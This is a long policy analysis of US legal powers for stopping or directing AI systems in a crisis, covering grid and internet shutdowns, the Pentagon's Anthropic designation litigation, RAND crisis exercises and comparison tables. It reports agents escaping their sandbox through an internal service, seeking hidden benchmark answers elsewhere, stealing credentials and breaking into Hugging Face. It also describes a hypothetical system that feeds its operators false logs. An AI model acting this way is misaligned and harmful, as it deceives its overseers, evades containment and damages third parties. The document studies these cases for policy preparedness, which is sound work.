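Colgan and colleagues rank cutting grid power last among six responses to a runaway AI system, because it is the least precise and the most costly. They think officials would most want to use it against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware the officials could identify. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data center. The system breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and gives the company false logs, so its monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer cannot switch the system off because it controls neither the adapted version nor the hardware.

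Even here, disconnecting the building from the grid might not stop the system. Data centers have backup power, and in two recent events it kept them running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also need the data center's operator to turn off the generators, but an operator willing to do that could instead switch off the right servers and leave the other tenants with power. An order to the utility is most useful when the operator refuses or cannot be reached, but those are also the cases in which the generators are most likely to keep the system running.

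Officials also have to find the system, which may be running somewhere much smaller and less visible than the data center where its developer trained it. If it can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can issue orders, cutting power to one building will not contain it.

Closing the network connections avoids the problem of backup generators, but officials would have to reach every company that connects the building to a network, and missing one could let the system out. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers to force such a disconnection ill-suited, untested or both. A single building with a few known connections is still the most promising target, if officials act before the system has spread.

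Shutting down the whole internet would be far more difficult. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers this as a response to an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. It finds that a shutdown would face major obstacles and probably would not be fully effective. The internet is highly redundant, and much of it is outside the United States, where Section 706 gives the president no power. A capable system might also find routes that people do not normally use.

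The harm to people would be much more certain. Hospitals, banks, emergency services and the armed forces all depend on the internet. Vermeer points out that a shutdown could at best contain the AI system, so people would still have to eradicate it by other means and coordinate that work without the internet. If the crisis were an attack on hospitals, a national shutdown could easily do more damage than the attackers.

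Participants in the RAND exercises wanted a much more selective approach. According to Smith and colleagues, they thought the government had a poor ability to shut down vulnerable machines and infrastructure, and they asked for a list of what to unplug first and a way to coordinate with the companies that run it. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines, though participants in two of the exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights. AI companies have begun building their own ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

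## What courts and Congress could do to stop an order

A company that receives an emergency order can ask a federal court to block it. Congress can end the emergency or change the statute behind the order, but the president can veto either step, so the company usually has a better chance in court. The main test so far is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, on which two courts reached opposite conclusions.

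### The designation of Anthropic

On February 27, 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to accept its terms, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." The company would still have to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

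Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3 under two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and companies must challenge its use directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that they knew of only one earlier public use of either kind of authority, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

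Anthropic sued in federal district court in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit on March 9. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26. Her August 27 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), favored the company on almost every claim. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation on April 8 and upheld it 2–1 on September 25.

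The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

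### Whether the statute covers the order

The most direct argument against an order is that Congress did not authorize it. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no statutory basis. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of certain sensitive systems, but does not let it decide whom a contractor may do business with outside its Pentagon work.

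The designation itself was harder to judge, and the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacks, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate."

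The D.C. Circuit majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about nefarious actors using deception, and warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

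*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading fits that description better, although the words "any person" give the majority some support. Every frontier developer has a usage policy, and if the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat nearly any of these policies as a supply-chain risk.

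If an order rests on a claim of very large power, a company can also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough to justify the order. A court is more likely to apply the doctrine if no earlier official used the statute that way.

The Supreme Court took this approach during the pandemic. A public health law let officials take measures they judged necessary to stop disease from spreading, and gave examples such as fumigation and pest control. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used it to ban evictions across most of the country. In August 2021 the Court ended the ban, although COVID-19 cases were rising, because it thought Congress would have spoken more clearly before granting so much power over landlords and tenants.

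This precedent would help a developer most against a sweeping order, such as a national system of licenses for AI chips under the Defense Production Act (DPA), and much less against an order that stopped one training run for 30 days. The doctrine is also unsettled in security cases. Only three justices relied on it in the tariff ruling, and Justice Kavanaugh has argued that it should not apply in national security and foreign policy cases. Endrias and Rozenshtein called the Anthropic designation a strong candidate for the doctrine, but Lin ruled for the company without relying on it.

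### Missing findings

Many emergency statutes require officials to find certain facts before they act. Under section 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

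Lin found that Hegseth had said milder measures were unavailable but had not shown that anyone had considered them. His six letters to congressional committees were identical and discussed no milder measures. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the risk assessment, a four-page memo, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. An obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude, and Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

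Judges are comfortable with procedural arguments because they can check whether officials followed the required steps without second-guessing a military judgment. But officials can often fix a procedural mistake. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had not given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a proper chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place.

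Constitutional due process can require steps that the statute does not. Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice and a chance to answer before the government acted, because the government had shown no urgency. That protection would be weaker in a real AI crisis. The government can freeze a suspected terrorist group's money without warning because the money might disappear, and it could make a similar argument about model weights that an attacker was about to copy.

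### Orders that punish speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for its opinions. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions without the speech.

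Lin did not have to decide whether an AI model is speech, because Amodei had criticized the Pentagon's position in interviews and public statements. Much of the evidence of motive came from Hegseth, who had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin concluded that the government had set out to make a public example of a critic, but the D.C. Circuit majority saw no constitutional violation in the parallel designation.

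A more careful administration could avoid most of this problem by saying less. If officials restricted a model after an accident and their documents discussed only what the model had done, the developer would have little evidence of retaliation, even if it was a prominent critic of the president.

### Whether training a model is expression

An order to retrain a model raises a different First Amendment question, because the government would be compelling a company to change the model's output. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) says that a model's trained values are arguably expressive choices.

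The best support for this is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how social media platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state cannot change the mix just to get the balance it prefers. Anthropic could argue that training Claude on written principles about how the model should behave is at least as expressive as deciding which posts to remove.

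The government would answer that the platforms were applying rules to particular posts, whereas a developer never sees most of what its model writes. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a platform lets an AI tool decide what counts as hateful. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that its chatbot's output was speech.

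Even if training is expression, the government can regulate it more easily when its reasons are unrelated to the message. An order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would target the values Anthropic chose, while an order to stop a model from writing code that disables hospital computers would target what the code does. The First Amendment is therefore likely to protect a developer better against an order to serve the government than against an order to withdraw a dangerous model.

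### Why courts defer, and when they stop

Judges defer to national security findings because officials have intelligence and expertise that courts lack, and because a mistaken ruling could get people killed. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk." In its order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war. The court said Anthropic had raised substantial challenges but did not decide them.

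The Pentagon had a serious argument for not depending on a supplier that could object to a lawful use in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to its restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in one operation. The Pentagon feared, too, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version of Claude to enforce the company's own moral views. Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation was unlawful, accepted that a supplier with this kind of control creates a single point of failure.

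Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining claim was that it could not trust the company.

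Distrust is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, and Lin's ruling allows it to do so. But distrust does not explain why the agency that regulates housing finance also had to stop using Claude. The government also undermined its claim when Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, to say "I think we are very close here" about a new contract.

Lin stopped deferring to officials when they could give no specific reason to expect sabotage. A judge in Washington also declined to defer to the Pentagon in 2021, when he blocked it from treating two Chinese technology companies, Xiaomi and Luokung, as Chinese military companies. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the Pentagon had given Luokung no notice or explanation. But the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears about Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.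 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

After an AI system had hurt people, officials would have much better evidence than Michael's memo. A developer would therefore probably be less likely to win in court than Anthropic's victory in California suggests.

### How long a company has to wait

Companies and agencies obeyed all of the 2026 orders long before a court made a final ruling on them.

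| Order | First compliance | First court decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-wide ban and contractor boycott, February 27 | Same day | Blocked after 27 days | Ruling for Anthropic after 181 days |
| Section 4713 designation, March 3 | Within days | Left in force after 36 days | Upheld after 206 days; rehearing requested |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Within hours | None | Commerce withdrew it after 18 days |

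Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued. If the company had challenged the June export order on the next business day, and a judge had also taken 17 days to rule, the decision would have come on July 2, two days after Commerce lifted the controls.

The losses during that time can be permanent. Anthropic estimated that the February and March actions, if fully enforced, would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that Anthropic could not recover such losses from the government even if it won.

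Amodei had tried to calm customers by saying publicly that the designation would not affect the vast majority of them. The court cited his statement as a reason to doubt how much harm the company was suffering. Any company in this position has the same problem, because reassuring its customers can weaken its claim of harm in court.

### Why an unlawful threat can work

Hegseth's boycott was dangerous to Anthropic even though no law supported it. Amazon and Google supply Anthropic's computing power and are also large military contractors. If they had taken his words literally and complied, Anthropic could have lost the servers it runs on. Law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that defense contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. A cautious contractor had good reason to follow that advice, because the Pentagon could punish it quietly by giving the next contract to someone else.

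Government lawyers later took a much narrower position, telling Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Hegseth never withdrew the announcement, and the concession did not bring back customers who had left.

A company can sometimes sue over a government threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not pressure third parties into punishing someone for protected speech. Most threats after an AI accident would be about safety, not speech, so that ruling would not cover them. When a company agrees to a request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 in June, there is no order to challenge.

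### How Congress can end an emergency

The National Emergencies Act gives Congress a fast procedure for ending a declared emergency. Once a member introduces a joint resolution, the committee has 15 days to report it, and the chamber normally votes within three more. The other chamber then has the same deadlines. Leaders can still avoid these deadlines, as in March 2025, when the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions to end the emergencies Trump had declared on February 1, which he was using for tariffs.

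The president's veto makes it hard for Congress to end an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress do so without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court ruled legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding that veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

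In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's border emergency but could not override his veto. Trump had asked for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, and Congress gave him $1.375 billion for fencing. On February 15 he signed the spending bill and declared a national emergency, which let him use $3.6 billion meant for military construction. The House voted 245–182 on February 26 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed 59–41 on March 14, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed the resolution the next day. On March 26 the House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds.

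Both chambers passed a second resolution that September, and Trump vetoed it too. The emergency lasted until Biden ended it on his first day in office, nearly two years after it began. Congress did end the COVID-19 national emergency by joint resolution in 2023, but Biden signed the resolution and had already planned to let the emergency end a month later.

Overriding Trump's veto in 2019 would have stopped only part of the spending, because he was also taking about $2.5 billion from military counter-drug funds under a law that did not require an emergency. The same limit would matter more for AI. Ending an emergency would stop the president from issuing new sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but it would not cancel a rated order, an export-control letter or a supply-chain designation. None of the 2026 orders against Anthropic depended on a declared emergency.

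### Expiry dates and money

Congress has more influence over a power that expires unless renewed, as under the Defense Production Act, because the president needs its votes to keep the power. Letting the whole law lapse would end useful powers along with the one Congress objected to, so members can instead demand changes in exchange for renewing it.

Congress can also withhold money. For example, it could forbid the Pentagon to spend money enforcing a particular designation, and put the ban in a large spending bill that the president would not want to veto. Withholding money works best against mobilization, because a month of priority computing time can cost the government tens of millions of dollars, and Title III loans and purchases cost far more. Restraining a company costs the government little. Commerce needed only a letter to take Anthropic's models offline, so Congress would have to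 explicitly ban spending any money to enforce such letters.

### Proposals for reform

The most common proposal, which came out of the border emergency, is to make emergencies expire unless Congress approves them. In 2019 Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it, and would require Congress to approve each yearly renewal. Opponents of an emergency would then need a simple majority in one chamber instead of two-thirds in both. The president would still have full emergency powers for the first month, when he most needs to act without waiting for Congress.

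The bill exempted emergencies that the president declared only to use IEEPA, because most emergencies in force support sanctions and Congress would otherwise have to vote on dozens of them every year. This exemption would remove most of the bill's value as a check on AI orders, since IEEPA is the main power over AI that requires a declaration.

On November 20, 2026, Somin was still arguing that the country has accumulated several potentially dangerous emergency powers that badly need reform. The Anthropic cases strengthen the argument for change but suggest that it should target something other than how long emergencies last. A 30-day limit on declared emergencies would not have affected the February ban, the designation or the June export order, and Commerce lifted the export order well within 30 days.

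A developer would gain more from changes to the standing powers. Congress could require officials to give a company written reasons within a few days of an order, and let a court review those reasons quickly under ordinary standards, which the export control law now prevents. It could also settle the dispute over section 4713 by adding the word "adversary." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the current reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Officials would object that written reasons could reveal intelligence, but a judge can read secret evidence privately, as already happens in sanctions cases. Any of these changes would reduce the president's own power, and would still need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

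## The powers applied to three crises

The powers a president can use after an AI crisis depend largely on who caused it. When an American company's system does the damage, the president cannot easily use the laws that Congress wrote for foreign threats. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

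### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that could reach an internal service for installing software but not the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note in that service on May 12, asking other agents for a missing file. The agents gradually turned the service into a message board, and by May 26 one had used it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the message board. They rebuilt the service, and by July 8 the agents had set up a new board on it.

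The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents began looking for the answers elsewhere. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. By July 12, agents had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to gain administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

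Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to *Trump Reveals If He’s Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). The research institute METR found that about 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on July 16, but did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI received its first security alert on July 19, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It traced the intrusion to its agents on July 20, eleven days after the hacking began, and disclosed its role the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

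### What the government did

The federal government does not appear to have ordered OpenAI to do anything. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the hacking only after the FBI had heard about it (Axios, *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026).

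On July 23, a White House official said that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also reported that two House members had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order a developer to shut down a model. On July 29, Trump told reporters, "We're looking at controls," but said he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China."

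Two days later, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Officials also met executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to preview a system of voluntary government reviews for new models, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Trump had asked for that system in June, before the intrusion.

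OpenAI acted on its own. It stopped the tests, deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had done most of the hacking, restricted researchers' access to it, and delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

The administration continued to favor cooperation in the autumn. On September 29, it announced an executive order and an accord with the industry, and Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of a role for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which normally helps protect civilian networks.

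### If OpenAI had refused to stop

OpenAI did most of what an emergency order might have demanded, so the government didn't have to find out whether it could compel the company. The government might have had to if OpenAI had told officials on July 21 that its tests were too valuable to interrupt.

On the first day, the Commerce Department could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. Commerce would have had to find an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models. The letter could have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that had taken part in the intrusion. But OpenAI's American employees could have kept running the internal prototype.

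The FBI could also have asked a judge for a warrant to seize the servers as evidence. Trump's June 2 executive order had told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal laws against people who use AI to break into computers (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The judge would have had to find probable cause of a crime, and intent would probably have been the obstacle. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, covers people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may not provide a clear answer. Prosecutors would have had a better case if OpenAI had kept the tests running after July 20, when it knew what its agents were doing.

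During the first week, officials could have defined an inquiry and used section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to demand OpenAI's logs and a list of everyone who had access to the prototype's weights. But a subpoena could not have stopped the tests.

A rated order might have helped the investigation more. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI had a program that gave trusted security teams better access to its models, and later admitted Hugging Face to it. The Department of Homeland Security could have ordered priority access to that program for its own investigators. The department would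 have had to connect the order to national defense, which is harder for an attack on one private company than for an attack on hospitals.

Within a month, the president could have started the procedure for a voluntary pause under section 708. The president would have had to find that there might be a direct threat to national defense, and the Attorney General and OpenAI would have had to agree. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, had signed a petition for tools to "buy time to address emerging risks."

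Commerce could also have tried to close the research cluster with an allocation order, but its rules require a supply problem and there wasn't one. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would have been little use because the threat came from an American company. The president also had no threat of war to justify closing OpenAI's cables, and the agents had not endangered the power grid.

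### A foreign state attacks the power grid

The president would have many more options if a foreign state had launched the attack. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed an open letter warning that AI-enabled cyberattacks on American infrastructure were a growing threat, according to CBS News' *Shocking details of OpenAI models' Hugging Face hack* (2026). Suppose such an attack shuts down power plants and water systems in three states, and intelligence agencies identify the country responsible within hours.

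On the first day, the president could declare a grid security emergency in writing. The energy secretary could then give orders to utilities, but only to protect the power system, so the orders would do little for the water systems. Homeland Security could place rated orders for computing power and repair services, and companies would have to answer within six hours. The department would have to show that its orders supported emergency preparedness or another defense program. The main obstacles would be money and defense contractors whose existing orders had the same priority.

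Once Treasury had evidence of who the attackers were, it could sanction them the same day under the existing order on cyberattacks. But officers of a foreign intelligence service may have no American property to freeze. Criminal investigators could seize the attackers' websites with a court order, but this might not stop them for long. The Justice Department seized four domains connected to Handala, an Iranian-linked hacking group, and the group soon claimed to have broken into the FBI director's personal email, according to FEDagent's *FBI Says Director Kash Patel’s Personal Email Hacked, No Government Data Compromised*.

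By the end of the first week, the president could proclaim a threat of war and take control of American cables under Section 706. He could easily justify the proclamation, but closing the networks would cut off the hospitals and utilities trying to recover. Commerce could also require licenses for the attackers' suppliers on national security grounds, though the attackers might already have all the chips they needed.

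If the attackers had used an American model, the president would also have a stronger case for restraining its developer. In June, Commerce only feared that foreign military intelligence might use Anthropic's models. After an attack, it could cite actual misuse in a similar letter, but would still have to defend the claim that remote use is an export. If the attackers had stolen the weights, they could keep running their copy, and no emergency power could reliably recover it. Emergency powers are therefore a poor substitute for good security. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of AI laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

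Within a month, the president could take ownership of property belonging to foreigners who he determined had planned or aided the attack. They could argue that a cyberattack is not an "attack" under IEEPA, which does not define the word. The president could also try to seize American data centers under the laws for war or imminent war, although their owners would object that a data center is not a factory. Title III funds could pay for replacement transformers, but manufacturers might need years to build them.

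### RAND's crisis game

The hardest case is one in which nobody knows who is responsible. RAND ran four exercises on this problem over two months beginning in spring 2025. According to Smith and colleagues, each lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 participants playing cabinet-level officials, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Participants needed no preparation. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, so the results partly show what outside experts would want officials to do.

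In the first turn, the deadly cyberattack on Los Angeles had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants badly wanted to know who was responsible, because they could not mobilize against China around Taiwan and also ask China for help against a runaway AI. They were more willing to take aggressive and disruptive measures if they thought more attacks were coming.

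They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second turn was set one week later. Participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. In all four exercises, participants wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

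Participants wanted a back channel to China already in place, backups for finance, food and health care, and a team that could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI model. In the two exercises where the public's role came up, they disagreed about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Many also thought the agents had spread so widely that no response was likely to work. Their advice is therefore more useful for preparing for a crisis than for ending one.

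### What the law would allow without a culprit

The exercises were about what officials would want, not which statutes they could use. On the first day, officials could use rated orders and DPA subpoenas, because neither depends on who launched the attack and both would only have to be connected to national defense. Officials could buy computing power and analysis from AI companies.

The president could also declare a grid security emergency because the attack had hit power systems. The energy secretary could then try to isolate a compromised data center that was endangering the grid. The Federal Power Act refers to a "malicious act" carried out through electronic communication, and a utility's lawyers might ask whether an AI system with no known motive can act maliciously. A judge would probably not block an order on that ground while the grid was failing.

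Officials might be tempted to pick a foreign suspect in the first week so that they could use IEEPA or Section 706, but identifying the real attacker could take much longer. In December 2020, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a joint group to respond to a large hack that was reportedly the work of Russian intelligence. Their statement, described in Defense Daily's *FBI, CISA, ODNI Coordinating Whole-Of-Government Response To Cyber Hack*, did not name a culprit. The government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service and imposed sanctions the following April.

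The Hugging Face case shows how easily officials could make a mistake. From July 16 to July 20, the public knew that an AI system had attacked the company but not whose it was. Hugging Face said the attacker might have used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and on July 15 *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported talk of White House action on them. An emergency ban on Chinese models would have punished the wrong country's developers and might have deprived Hugging Face of the Chinese model it was using to investigate.

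Once officials knew that uncontrolled agents were responsible, the president could argue that the threat came substantially from abroad because the agents were running on servers around the world. That might be enough to declare an emergency under IEEPA, but Treasury would still need to find foreign property connected to the agents. Section 706 would remain a poor fit because no country was threatening war.

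By the end of the first month, allocation could be much easier to justify, because uncompromised computing power would be scarce if the agents had taken over many data centers. Commerce could then limit how many chips developers used for training and reserve the rest for defense, once it had written a plan and the president had made any findings the Act required.

Officials could do much of this preparation now. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended an AI emergency response unit, regular drills and written plans with specific triggers. RAND's participants still saw no adequate plan a year later.

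### The powers compared

In the table, "strong" means the power suits the purpose and has a fairly secure legal basis. "Moderate" means it would work only in some cases or its legal basis is disputed, and "weak" means it would rarely help.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Restraint | Mobilization | Foreign action | Precedent for use on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA rated orders | A national defense need | Hours to days | Weak: they delay a developer only while the government needs its chips. | Strong: companies must serve the government first. | Weak: they mainly bind companies in the United States. | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026 but issued no order. |
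| DPA allocation | A defense need and a supply problem | Days to weeks | Moderate: Commerce can halt production but must justify it by a shortage. | Moderate: Commerce can reserve capacity but has little recent experience. | Weak: it governs mainly the American market. | None |
| DPA information demands | A need for information to administer the Act | Days for a subpoena, months for a survey | Weak: they reveal a danger but cannot stop it. | Moderate: they help officials find chips and models. | Weak: foreign companies can often ignore them. | Biden required developers to report from early 2024. |
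| DPA voluntary agreements | A possible direct threat to national defense | Weeks | Moderate: developers can pause together, but only if they agree. | Moderate: companies can coordinate production. | Weak: foreign rivals need not join. | None |
| DPA Title III | A shortfall in an essential product | Months to years | Weak: it pays companies to produce more. | Moderate: it can expand capacity, but slowly. | Weak: it can only reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. | None known |
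| Seizure laws | War, imminent war or an unfilled military order | Days in wartime, months otherwise | Weak: Congress wrote them to keep plants producing. | Moderate: officials could run a data center, but its staff could leave. | Weak: they cover plants in the United States. | None |
| Export-control letters | A national security or foreign policy risk | Hours | Moderate: they can remove a public model but barely affect an internal one. | Weak: they give the government no computing power. | Strong: they can cut foreign buyers off from chips. | Commerce used one against Anthropic in June 2026. |
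| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a substantially foreign threat | Hours under an existing order | Weak: it needs a foreign threat and foreign property. | Weak: the president can take only certain foreigners' property. | Strong: Treasury can freeze assets and ban transactions. | Biden restricted American investment in Chinese AI. |
| Section 706 | War or a threat of war for cables | Hours | Weak: a data center can keep computing without a connection. | Moderate: the government can control networks in wartime. | Weak: its authority ends at the border. | None |
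| Federal Power Act | A grid attack or electricity shortage | Hours | Weak: officials can justify cutting power mainly when the grid is in danger. | Moderate: officials can direct electricity where they need it. | Weak: it covers only American electricity. | Officials called on data centers' generators in January 2026. |
| Supply-chain risk designation | A written finding of risk | Days | Weak: the developer loses government business but can keep running its models. | Weak: it removes a supplier. | Moderate: it can keep foreign suppliers out of sensitive systems. | The Pentagon designated Anthropic in March 2026. |

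### Whether the law favors acceleration and foreign blame

These statutes could lead a president to respond to an AI disaster by using more AI and blaming another country, because the DPA is designed to increase or redirect supply and IEEPA requires a foreign threat. The president has one strong power for mobilization and two for foreign action, but none for restraining AI.

The June order against Anthropic is the best evidence against this view, because it restrained an American company within hours. That weakens the claim that the law favors acceleration. But Commerce justified the order by saying that foreign military intelligence might use the models, which supports the claim that the law favors blaming foreign actors. Officials who worry about an American model have a strong incentive to describe the problem as foreign.

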